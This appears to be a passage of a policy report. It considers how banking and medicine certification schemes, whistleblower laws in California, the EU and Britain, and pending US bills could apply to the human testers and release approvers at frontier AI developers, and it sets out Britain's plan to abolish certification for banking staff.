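The personal right to refuse can be applied to AI, but it needs changes. A medicine batch stays in quarantine until a QP is willing to certify it, whereas if five AI approvers decide by majority, one who is right to refuse can be outvoted. If each approver had a veto, an overcautious one might hold up a useful model for months, because without a specification nobody could prove her wrong.

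A reasonable compromise would let any refusal stop the release until a senior manager overrules it in writing. The company would send both people's reasons to whoever supervises it. It should also have to show the refusal to any other approver it asks, which medicines law does not require. Quarantine is easy to copy, since the company's systems could block customers from using a model until an approval is recorded.

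A file with defined contents would help approvers at least as much as it helps QPs. It could include reports of all test attempts, the second team's results, unresolved incidents and the hazards that nobody tested for. An approver who received the file without the second team's results could send it back as incomplete, which is easier than telling colleagues that she doubts their model. Like a QP, she could rely on other people's work if she had good reason to trust it.

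Authorisation by type would carry over from aviation. An approver who understands chatbots may know little about agents with open internet access or models connected to laboratory equipment. Her authorisation should list the kinds of model she can judge, defined by their capabilities and what they can access, because product names are a poor guide to either.

The aviation rule on recent experience would be harder to copy. Aircraft of one type can fly for decades, so many engineers know it. But when a company builds a new kind of AI model, nobody has six months' experience of it. Even on familiar models, an approver might vote only five times a year. Practice cases with planted flaws could count towards the approver's experience, and for a new kind of model the company could require a second approver and an outside opinion.

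An AI approver should not have to certify full compliance, as a Qualified Person does for medicines, because there is no complete standard for a new model to comply with. She could instead sign a statement that she has read the listed evidence, that in her judgement it supports the release, and that certain hazards remain untested. Proposals to license AI engineers would make the final approver answer for the whole product. It seems fairer to hold her liable only for the statement she signed.

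The rule on unexpected events would have to be stricter for AI. A QP can pass a batch after a fault in the factory because the finished medicine can still meet its specification. Suppose a model fails a task 49 times and then completes it once by a method that nobody can explain. The approver has no specification to check the model against, so the release should wait until someone has explained the result, or until the company has added safeguards that would work even if the model could complete the task every time.

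## Who would issue the certificate and under what law

An AI developer that certified its own testers and release approvers would be judging people whose job includes stopping its launches. A bank has a milder conflict of interest, because it stands to lose its own money if it certifies a reckless trader. The case for leaving the certificate to the employer has four premises:

1. The employer knows the person best.
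2. It has good reason to refuse unsuitable staff.
3. It will not use the power against its critics.
4. A senior manager who answers for the process will keep it honest.

### The employer's knowledge

An outside assessor would have to ask the developer for its test logs, access records and meeting minutes, and would depend on the developer to hand over any that reflect badly on it.

But a company can hold information that nobody in it reads. Google had the records of Linwei Ding's uploads for more than a year and a half before it searched them. A company may also have nobody who can judge a specialist's technical work. If it employs only one virologist, her manager can tell whether she is candid and careful with deadlines, but not whether she has misread a test on growing viruses.

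The company could ask an outside virologist to review her findings and still make the decision itself. An outsider would find day-to-day conduct much harder to judge. The premise therefore seems sound for conduct, and for technical skill where the company has a second person with the same expertise.

### The cost of refusing a specialist

An unfit tester can expose a developer to a lawsuit or damage its reputation, so the developer has some reason to refuse her. About half of the American financial advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, which suggests that employers often act when misconduct comes to light. But a tester's mistakes may stay hidden, and most of the harm may fall on people outside the company.

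Suppose a developer's only virologist has become careless. Refusing to renew her certificate would delay a launch and cost the company £40 million. Renewing it would add a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that costs the company £500 million and strangers £50 billion. The expected cost of that risk is £5 million for the company and £500 million for strangers. Renewing therefore leaves the company £35 million better off, but everyone together £465 million worse off. These figures are invented, but a company could face this choice even if everyone in it were honest.

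The company would prefer to refuse her only if it expected to pay more than 7 per cent of the strangers' losses. Legal liability could create that expectation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a draft American bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's review of a proposed federal framework, calls such liability the hardest piece to pin down. A company also cannot pay more than it owns.

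In most cases the employer could ease the pressure by narrowing an employee's certificate and keeping her on. That would not help a developer whose only virologist is unfit to judge biology tests. Such a developer would need two qualified people for each hazard, or an arrangement to borrow one, well before it had to consider refusing anyone a certificate.

### Employees who criticised their company

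Several disputes at OpenAI give reason to doubt that a developer would always judge employees' fitness separately from their criticism of the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 because he would not sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

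OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024. He later said that the company had reprimanded him for sending its board a memo about weak security, and that its stated reason for dismissing him was that he had leaked a document by sharing it with outside researchers. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

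Outsiders can hardly tell who is right about either dismissal. If true, both accusations would matter under the FCA's fitness criteria, since a leak can cast doubt on someone's integrity and discrimination is misconduct. An employer that wanted to refuse a critic a certificate could therefore cite accusations like these. The refusal could harm her more than a dismissal, because under a rule like the one for banks it would appear in her references for six years.

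Supporters of employer certification can reply that it leaves evidence. Most American employees can be fired without a stated reason, but a law could require employers to give full written reasons for refusing a certificate. If a tester passed three assessments and failed the fourth a month after reporting a danger, her earlier files would support a claim of retaliation, but only if someone outside the company could read them. Because developers may misuse the power to refuse certificates, an outsider should hear the appeal of anyone who has reported a danger, and the company should have to prove that it would have refused the certificate even without the report.

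### Protection for someone who reports a danger

Suppose a tester tells a government agency that her company is about to release a model that could help people make a biological weapon. Three months later, the company refuses to renew her certificate, citing poor judgement. Her protection would depend on where she works.

In California she could rely on SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports having reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Refusing her a certificate because of her report would presumably count as retaliation. She may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The law does not list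 the press or the public, so it would not have protected the public warnings that Kokotajlo wanted to be free to give.

The threshold is also high. Sayidali and colleagues say that a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A tester who feared that a model would help someone poison 20 people would have to show that her company had broken SB 53 or another law.

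Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Testers and release approvers seem to fit this definition easily. Engineers who control access to model weights probably fit too, because some kinds of unauthorised access count as critical safety incidents. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, SB 53 protects other employees only if they report a breach of the law itself, and the boundary between the two groups is ambiguous.

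A certificate could settle some of this ambiguity by stating in writing that the holder assesses such risks. But the company might then argue that a tester who had lost her certificate was no longer covered, so a certification law should protect anyone who held one when they learned of the danger.

Contractors have less protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 removed contractors and board members from the group it protects. The draft definition of certified jobs includes contractors who work under the developer's direction, so some of them could be refused a certificate without SB 53's protection against reprisals.

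If the tester sued and showed that her report had contributed to the refusal, the developer would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have refused her anyway. She could recover her lawyers' fees if she won. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages, and expects litigation to be long and expensive. California also requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, though anonymity may do little to protect a tester if only three people could have known about the result.

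The European Union gives her broader protection in some ways. Its 2019 whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. It forbids reprisals such as bad appraisals, bad references and the cancellation of a licence or permit, so refusing a certificate would almost certainly count. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for other reasons. She must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information concerns a breach of EU law. The AI Act makes this test easier to meet because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

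British law has no rules specifically for AI staff. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information shows, for example, that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger. An appeal tribunal has read "likely" to mean more probable than not. A tester who thinks a release has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe might therefore not be protected, although she could argue that exposing people to such a chance already endangers them.

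The Act makes it fairly easy to report to regulators on an official list, but none of them is responsible for supervising frontier developers. A report to AISI, which is not a regulator, might have to meet the stricter tests for disclosures to outsiders. The Act also generally does not protect job applicants outside the health service, so the tester would probably have no claim under it if a second developer refused to hire her because of her report.

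American federal law protects private-sector staff mainly when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not the company had broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. Congress had passed neither when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards, but did not include whistleblower protection in their minimum demands.

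### Blame and the responsible senior manager

The FCA can act against a senior manager at a British bank if the firm breaks a rule in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A senior manager in charge of certification therefore has a personal reason to question a process that nobody ever fails. Her counterpart at an AI developer would answer only to the chief executive, who may want to launch the system more than anyone else at the company.

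Certificates could also help executives shift blame onto junior staff. After a harmful release, they could point out that a certified tester had cleared the model and certified approvers had voted to release it. Where AI agents did most of the testing, the person who accepted their report would be the obvious one to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system over which they had little control.

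An investigator can use the same records to trace blame to senior managers if the company writes them properly. In the earlier example of a missed hacking ability, the employer had given the tester three days and refused her request for more tokens. If the file shows who refused it and why, the investigator can question that person first. An employer should record every refused request for time, staff or computing power, and each incident review should cover the senior manager's decisions as well as the tester's.

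American proposals already include a version of the responsible senior manager. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law, would require each developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its safety framework, the document describing how it will test for and reduce severe risks. A law should make an executive answerable before it requires certificates for testers.

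### A regulator, a professional body or an independent assessor

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards left certification to employers partly because so many people would need it. That reason hardly applies to AI. Ten developers with 40 certified people each would need 400 assessments a year, far fewer than the senior manager applications British regulators already handle. If each assessment took three working days, six full-time assessors could do them.

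The table compares the possible certifiers. The speeds are rough guesses.

| Certifier | Knowledge of the person's work | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Sees it daily, but may lack a second specialist | Weak when a launch depends on the person | Days |
| Regulator | Relies on the company's records unless its staff work on site | Strong towards the company, weaker towards politicians | Weeks or months |
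| Professional body | Knows general skills but not the particular job | Fair, although its members work for developers | Months |
| Independent assessor | Good if it can watch the work for a while | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Weeks |

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five frontier labs, government-run testing of models could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. It also warns that the framework's pre-release check will be only as strong as the staff and tools at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. A regulator that certified people would have the same difficulty, because anyone able to judge an expert tester could probably earn more working as one.

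Others would prefer private assessors. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI changes faster than any law can, so governments should rely on a competitive market of independent verifiers. Competition might improve the verifiers' work, but a developer could choose the most lenient one.

To guard against this, ARI proposes that developers pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers. The regulator would also rotate the verifiers, restrict moves between verifiers and the developers they examine, and cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from any one developer. A strict cap would be hard to set in such a small industry, because a verifier that split its work equally between five developers would still get 20 per cent of its income from each. ARI therefore proposes that the government do all the examinations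 at first and keep a share of them permanently.

The risk with a government certifier is that it could abuse its discretion. ARI reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. An official with similar discretion over individuals could remove a tester whose findings embarrassed the government, or an engineer from an unpopular country.

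The employer seems best placed to issue the certificate, because it can act within a day and sees things that no outsider will. An outside body should take over the decisions in which the employer's interest is strongest. It could set the minimum standard, read a random sample of files each year, and hear appeals. If it found from the sample that an employer was renewing certificates without looking at the evidence, it could take over that employer's assessments until the employer's process improved.

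### Four legal supports in banking

A bank's certificate would mean much less without the law behind it. Doing regulated financial business without permission is a crime in Britain, and the regulators can restrict or withdraw a bank's permission if it ignores its duties. The regulators also define which jobs need a certificate and what fitness means, so a bank cannot choose to exempt a trader whose job is covered. They can hold the senior manager in charge of the process to account.

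Section 56 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 also lets either regulator ban an unfit person from some or all regulated work at any firm, whereas an employer's refusal to certify someone covers only that company. A banned person can challenge the decision before a tribunal, and working in breach of the ban is an offence.

Frontier developers have few of these supports, as the table shows.

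| | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate as a developer | Not required | Not required, but developers must notify the European Commission of the most capable models | Not required |
| Regulator with a rulebook | None for frontier AI; AISI tests models by agreement | The Commission, which enforces the AI Act | State authorities, such as California's Attorney General; no federal rulebook |
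| Senior manager named by law | None | None, though the code of practice asks signatories to assign responsibilities | None at federal level |
| Power to ban unfit technical staff | None | None | None |

The European Commission comes closest to having the powers needed. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and, if necessary, order them to withdraw a model. It could check whether a company had assigned responsibilities as promised, but it could not stop a particular tester from working. British courts can disqualify people from being directors of any company, but that would not affect a tester or an engineer who never sat on a board.

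A British certification law would therefore need to create most of this itself. It could do without full authorisation if it defined the developers it covered, but a regulator and an appeal to an outside body would be harder to leave out. The definition could depend on how much computing power and money developers spend on training. ARI's blueprint uses both measures, though it concedes that computing power is an imperfect guide to what a model can do.

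### The bills before Congress

In the United States, agreement seems to be forming on regulating company documents rather than individual staff. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Three bills in Congress would go further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

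| Proposal | Who checks the models | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

None of the three is law. Hashim and colleagues describe duties for companies and controls on models, but mention no duties for individual staff. The sponsors' summary in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency, and also mentions no duties for individual staff.

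Jacobs defended the SAFE AI Act by saying that "no industry gets to police itself". Employer certification is open to that criticism if nobody supervises it. But under her bill, evaluators would already be working inside the companies, where they could see whether an approver had time to read the evidence or a tester had left out attempts. They could also inspect certification files at little extra cost.

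The bill also offers a possible legal basis for certificates, since it would let CAISI require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". A regulator could reasonably decide that oversight is not meaningful if the person doing it lacks the skill or the time. ARI's blueprint suggests two criteria for judging this in automated AI research: whether a supervisor can still check each action properly given the volume and speed of the AI's output, and whether the supervisor has enough information and resources. An annual assessment could apply both criteria to a named person.

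The MONITOR Act might support certificates in a different way. If a model needs approval before release, the regulator could ask who settled the test findings and whether those people held valid certificates. Senator Adam Schiff, the Act's sponsor, had already praised independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). The revised FRONTIER Act offers a weaker basis for certification because it sets no binding federal safety standards for a certificate to support.

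States could act sooner. Most of the SAFE AI Act would start only after 18 months, in the middle of 2028 at the earliest. None of the three current bills would override stronger state rules, so California could add a certification duty to SB 53 even if one of them passed. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. It grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it would override so many state laws.

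### What a developer could do without a law

A developer could adopt most of the scheme voluntarily. It could publish its list of certified jobs, make a named executive responsible for the assessments, and give each certified person a contractual right to written reasons and an outside appeal. It could also pay an independent organisation to read a sample of the assessment files. If 40 people were certified and each yearly assessment took two days, the assessments would take about 80 working days a year.

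The contract could also fill some of the gaps in whistleblower law. It could give a British tester the right to report dangers to AISI, however unlikely, and give a contractor in California the same protection as an employee. The developer should also promise never to make a departing employee's shares depend on silence. This promise is safer in a contract than in a policy, because the company cannot easily change a contract without the employee's agreement.

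Each year the company could publish how many people it assessed, limited and refused, how many left before their assessment was complete, and how many appealed. Figures for such a small group might identify someone who had failed, so the company may have to combine several years' figures.

California's SB 53 could make part of this enforceable. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer would risk a penalty if its framework allowed only certified people to settle test findings and it then let an uncertified manager do so. Any employee in California who reported the breach should also have protection, even one who is not a covered employee.

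A million dollars is little compared with the value of a launch. The developer could also rewrite its framework, although it would have to publish its reasons for a material change. The value of the promise would depend on how closely the state checks that it is kept. California is still working out how to implement SB 53, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect its choices to matter for AI governance around the world.

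A single developer could not keep a dishonest engineer out of the industry, but it could ask certified staff to agree in advance that it may give future employers an honest reference, including any finding of unfitness and the employee's reply. Developers should not agree among themselves to reject every applicant whom one of them has refused. Such an agreement may break competition law, and it would let one company with a grudge against a critic end her career at all of them.

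## Why Britain plans to end certification in banking

Britain is preparing to abolish the duty to certify banking staff, which an AI certification law would copy. The government and the regulators think the benefits of yearly certificates don't justify the burden on firms, and most respondents to the government's consultation agreed. How much this should worry designers of a scheme for AI staff depends on how good the evidence is and whether the same reasons apply outside finance.

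### What ten years of certification showed

In the PRA's December 2020 evaluation of the SMCR, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said that the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is weak evidence about certification, because the firms were judging the whole regime, including the senior manager rules and the Conduct Rules. They were also answering their own supervisor, so few would have wanted to say that the regime had no effect.

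The FCA had examined certification more closely in an August 2019 review of banks. Most could not show that their assessments were effective or that they applied the same standard throughout the firm, so an outsider could not tell whether the assessments were good.

In 2023 the Treasury called for evidence on the regime, and the two regulators published a discussion paper. According to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the replies and later talks with the industry showed a "widespread appetite to streamline the regime" without undermining its benefits. When the government consulted on repeal in July 2025, it said that yearly renewal and the wide range of jobs covered "drive cost with limited benefits".

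Counting fines and bans would not show whether certification works. The regulators can fine a certified trader for breaking the Conduct Rules and ban an unfit one under section 56, but neither power depends on the trader holding a certificate. A rise in bans might mean that certification had exposed more unfit traders, or that it had failed to keep them out.

Two of the best-known penalties under the regime were imposed on senior managers. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that a supplier was ready to run the bank's new computer system. The move to that system had locked many customers out of their accounts. Abarca was in much the same position as a release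 approver who accepts a reassuring report, but the PRA could hold him to account as a senior manager, without relying on certification.

Researchers could learn more by comparing misconduct at firms that had joined the regime with misconduct at firms that had not, since the regime began with banks in 2016 and covered most regulated firms by 2021, according to EconoTimes. But they would struggle to isolate the effect of certificates, because the other parts of the regime arrived at about the same time. Reported misconduct could also rise when firms start looking for it, even if their staff are behaving better.

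Much of the evidence on both sides is therefore the firms' own opinion. The regime as a whole may have improved behaviour, as they said, even if the certificate adds little, as many of them now say.

### The 58 replies to the Treasury

The case for repeal draws heavily on 58 replies to HM Treasury's consultation of July to October 2025. They came from banks, insurers and other financial firms, as well as trade associations, professional bodies, consumer representatives and members of the public. In its April 2026 response, the Treasury reports that "a significant majority" favoured removing certification from the Act.

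Large firms complained that they had to do thousands of individual assessments, which took up the time of line managers, personnel staff and compliance staff. Several respondents called the certificate a formality that offered little assurance beyond firms' own records. Respondents also objected to certifying junior staff, managers of certified staff, and people already covered by other rules, such as material risk takers, who are subject to special pay rules.

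A small minority of respondents wanted to keep the legal duty. They argued that it supports a culture of individual accountability below senior managers, and feared that standards would become inconsistent without it, particularly at smaller firms. Some respondents also worried that repeal might signal that the fitness of these staff matters less, or that firms might cut back oversight of staff who deal with customers.

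HM Treasury concluded that a decade of experience shows that several of the statutory requirements do not further improve governance or conduct. The replies are not enough to support this conclusion, because firms know what the paperwork costs them but are less able to judge how much misconduct it prevents, and customers would receive part of that benefit. HM Treasury's account of the replies on certification does not say how many people firms had refused, moved or retrained after an assessment. Those figures would help show whether the process was a formality, although they would miss anyone who behaved better because they expected to be assessed.

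The complaint that certificates add little to firms' own records is also ambiguous, because nobody will know why firms keep good records until the duty to certify has gone. They may want to know whether their staff are fit, in which case they will carry on after repeal, or they may keep the records because the law requires them to reach a decision about each person every year.

Some respondents suggested smaller changes, such as dropping the certificate, reviewing people less often or narrowing the definition of certified jobs. Most supporters of reform thought minor amendments would not reduce the burden much, because the rigidity came from the legislation. HM Treasury decided to remove certification from the Act and let the regulators write whatever rules they thought necessary for staff below senior manager level.

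### The proposal of October 2026

The reform has two phases. In April 2026 the regulators made changes that did not need a new law, including lighter yearly renewals. They also stopped requiring several certificates for overlapping functions, which they expected to cut the number of certification roles by close to 15 per cent (Brusnahan, *FCA and PRA streamline and simplify senior managers regime*). The second phase is meant to go much further. The FCA (2026) linked it to the government's Leeds reforms, a package of changes to financial regulation that includes halving the regime's burden on firms.

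On 22 October the FCA and PRA opened consultations on this second phase. EconoTimes reports that about 139,000 certified people would no longer need certificates. Employers would still have to check that relevant staff are competent and suitable and meet conduct standards.

Firms would therefore no longer have to put their conclusion in a certificate that expires. The expiry date forces an employer to decide again, whereas the regime before 2016 mostly checked people before appointment. After repeal, a firm might still check its traders every year, or it might check them carefully at hiring and then only if something went wrong.

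Regulators would also hear less about misconduct. For most staff below senior manager who are subject only to the individual Conduct Rules, firms would report a disciplinary case only if it ended in dismissal or a final written warning, and they could take up to 14 months to report it.

The FCA accepts that less oversight could raise risk by leaving regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. As safeguards, it points to the duties firms would keep and the rules that hold senior managers accountable.

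For some senior posts at banks and the larger firms, employers would also only have to notify the regulators of an appointment, instead of getting their approval. Lawyers have warned that this could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. Some respondents to the Treasury had similarly warned that pressure from a group's headquarters might lead firms to make unsuitable appointments. Notified managers would remain accountable under the same rules as approved ones, so the regulators could still act against them after they were appointed.

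The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurance underwriters at Lloyd's of London, called for faster implementation of the changes (Recamara, 2026, *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*).

The regulators cannot abolish the duty themselves, because it is in an Act of Parliament. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), the government will repeal sections 63E and 63F and time the change to match any replacement rules. The timetable depends on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which started in the House of Lords and reached the Commons in September 2026. It had apparently reached committee stage there by 27 November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). MPs must still complete the later stages, and the Lords must agree to any changes they make.

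Replies to the FCA's consultation are due by 22 January 2027. The FCA expects to publish final rules in the first half of the year and bring them into force in the second half, if the bill passes in time.

### What a certificate costs

The FCA estimates that its proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, after a one-off transition cost of £61.7 million. Dividing the yearly saving by the 139,000 certified people gives about £1,650 per person.

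That is the most firms could save per person by ending certification alone, because the total also includes savings from the other proposals, such as fewer approvals of senior managers. The figure is not the full cost of certifying someone, because a bank would keep many of its checks after repeal and the saving excludes them. An AI developer starting from nothing would have to pay for those checks too.

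The FCA's other figures give a more cautious estimate. The FCA expects the proposals to cut firms' yearly SMCR costs by about 53 per cent, which implies that the regime now costs them about £434 million a year. Even if firms spent all of that on certified staff, the cost would be roughly £3,100 per certified person.

The table applies both rates to AI staff. The group of 40 comes from the hypothetical developer in the earlier example, and the group of 300 is about the number that seven or eight developers of that size would have between them.

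| Certified AI staff | At £1,650 each | At £3,100 each |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | £66,000 a year | £124,000 a year |
| 300 | £0.5 million a year | £0.9 million a year |

Assessing a tester properly would probably cost more than assessing a mortgage adviser, because a second team has to repeat some of the tester's work. If each assessment cost ten times the lower rate, 300 assessments a year would cost about £5 million. Companies that spend billions on computers could easily afford that. Getting enough time from the few people who can judge a tester's work would be harder.

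The case for certification looks very different in banking and AI when its cost is compared with the losses it might prevent. Knight Capital's faulty deployment cost it more than $460 million, roughly £300 million at the time. If ending certification saved British firms the full £229.9 million a year, keeping it would be worthwhile only if it prevented a loss the size of Knight's about every 16 months. The invented AI disaster costs strangers £50 billion, so spending £0.5 million a year on certificates would be worthwhile if it reduced the yearly chance of such a disaster by one in 100,000.

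Certification looks like good value on this calculation, but so would almost any cheap precaution, such as spending £0.5 million on a few more testers or on computing power for longer tests. The calculation shows that cost is a poor reason to reject certificates for AI staff, but it isn't evidence that they would reduce the risk at all.

### Ireland and Australia

Other countries have made different choices about staff below the top. Since December 2023, financial firms in Ireland have had to certify every year that each person in a "controlled function" meets the central bank's standards of fitness and probity. These functions include the top posts, for which the central bank must also approve candidates in advance.

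Ireland is also trimming its regime. In November 2026 its central bank announced plans to cut by 60 per cent the number of posts that need advance approval, after an external review found that its list was significantly longer than other countries' lists (The Irish Times, *Central Bank plans 60% cut in finance roles requiring pre-vetting*, 2026). That approval is separate from the employer's yearly certificate.

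Australia has no certified tier. Its Financial Accountability Regime, which began to replace an earlier scheme for banks in March 2024, applies to directors and senior executives. Firms must register them with the regulators and hold back part of their bonuses for several years. The executives must act honestly and carefully, and take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of the law.

| | Yearly certificate from the employer | Regulator's part in top appointments |
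|---|---|---|
| Britain now | Staff in listed jobs below senior manager | Approves them |
| Britain as proposed | None | Approves some and receives notice of others |
| Ireland | Everyone in a controlled function, including top posts | Approves those on a list that is due to shrink |
| Australia | None | Registers them |

These differences do not show which system works best, because Irish certification is too recent to assess and Australian banks differ from British ones in much more than their accountability rules.

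But designers of an AI scheme could learn from both countries. The British rule doesn't require the chief executive to hold a certificate, which leaves a gap when only the chief executive formally approves a release. The Irish rule would close that gap by requiring one. The employer would then be judging its own head, so someone on the board or outside the company would have to make the assessment.

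References can work without certificates. Australia's securities regulator requires firms to exchange references about financial advisers and mortgage brokers under a common procedure. An AI law could require the same for testers and for the engineers who control access to model weights. This would make it harder for someone who had falsified records at one developer to hide it from the next.

### Too many people in low-risk jobs

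The complaint about large numbers hardly applies to frontier developers. Forty assessments a year is manageable, and even certifying everyone who can reach the weights would raise the number in the example to only 180. One disadvantage of a small scheme is that each developer would spread the cost of writing procedures and training assessors over far fewer people than a large bank does.

British respondents objected to the range of jobs covered as well as the number. They asked the regulators to concentrate on jobs with real potential to cause harm, and complained that the present rules extend well beyond these. The draft definition of AI jobs is already close to this request, because it covers people who make specific decisions but not those who only prepare or carry them out.

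The same criticism applies to the draft's rule, copied from banking, that anyone who manages a certified person needs a certificate. Respondents singled out the banking rule as inefficient. In the draft's example, the rule accounts for seven of the 40 people certified. A manager who only approves a tester's holidays and pay poses little risk, but one who sets the deadline for a test or can refuse a request for more computing power can change the finding without signing it. The AI rule should cover only the second kind of manager.

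Banks also complained that they had no room to adjust, because the Act itself requires yearly assessments and sets the broad test for which jobs need certification. An AI law could avoid this by stating the duty in general terms and leaving the list of jobs and the timing of assessments to a regulator's rules. Those rules would need some limits. A minority of the Treasury's respondents feared that regulators free to write their own rules might recreate the old burdens, and a few expected frequent changes that firms would struggle to keep up with.

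### Checks that already exist

Some certificates in banking repeat at least part of what other rules require, which is a good reason to drop them. Many investment advisers must already hold a qualification and keep up their training, and pay rules already discourage material risk takers from chasing short-term profits.

No comparable rules apply to individual testers and release approvers at AI developers. The EU code's standard for testers applies only to whole teams. Repeating a test can reveal a wrong result, but it will not reveal a pattern of careless testing unless somebody connects that result with the tester's other work.

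The argument that certification duplicates other checks is stronger for engineers who control access to model weights. Signatories to the EU code must already carry out background checks on these engineers, and a well-run security team would review the access they grant. A yearly certificate would add a decision by someone who has reviewed all this evidence together. That may be worth having, but the gain is smaller than for a tester whom nobody else assesses.

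More overlap could appear later. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act and put government evaluators inside AI companies, the evaluators might learn more about how testers work than a yearly assessment would reveal. A certification law should therefore let a developer use the evaluators' reports as evidence and skip any check that would repeat their work.

### Renewals that become a formality

The complaint about empty renewals is the most likely to apply to AI. The firms that called the certificate a formality had built systems for it and had a regulator that could punish them for neglect. An AI developer would have less experience of such assessments and a stronger motive to pass someone whose work a launch depended on.

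AI developers have one advantage over banks, because they can repeat a tester's experiments or send an engineer fake requests for access. An assessor who did this could not just copy last year's form. But these checks take effort, and a company could meet a duty to issue certificates without doing any.

A law could require the checks and let the employer decide what form the record takes. An employer might, for example, try to reproduce a random sample of a tester's findings each year and record what it did about any differences. This would keep the useful part of certification even if the certificate were abolished. It would also give outsiders evidence to examine, which most of the banks in the FCA's 2019 review could not provide.

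### The safeguards that banks would keep

The FCA is willing to accept more risk partly because other protections would remain. Repeal would remove the certificate, but banks would still need permission to operate, their senior managers would still be accountable, and regulators could still ban people.

Frontier developers lack most of these protections, so someone who thinks Britain is right to end certification in banking could still support it for AI. The decision in banking is whether a tenth year of certificates adds enough to an already extensive set of rules, while in AI, certification would be one of the first rules about individuals.

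The same comparison also strengthens the case for making AI executives accountable before requiring certificates. If the FCA is right that senior managers' accountability makes up for no longer certifying the staff below them, an AI executive who faced a personal penalty for ignoring bad test results would have a reason to check her testers' fitness without a law requiring her to do it every year.

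Lawmakers can wait to decide until the British regulators publish their final rules, due in 2027. The rules should show which checks the FCA and PRA, after ten years of experience, still consider worth requiring for staff below senior manager, and for which jobs.
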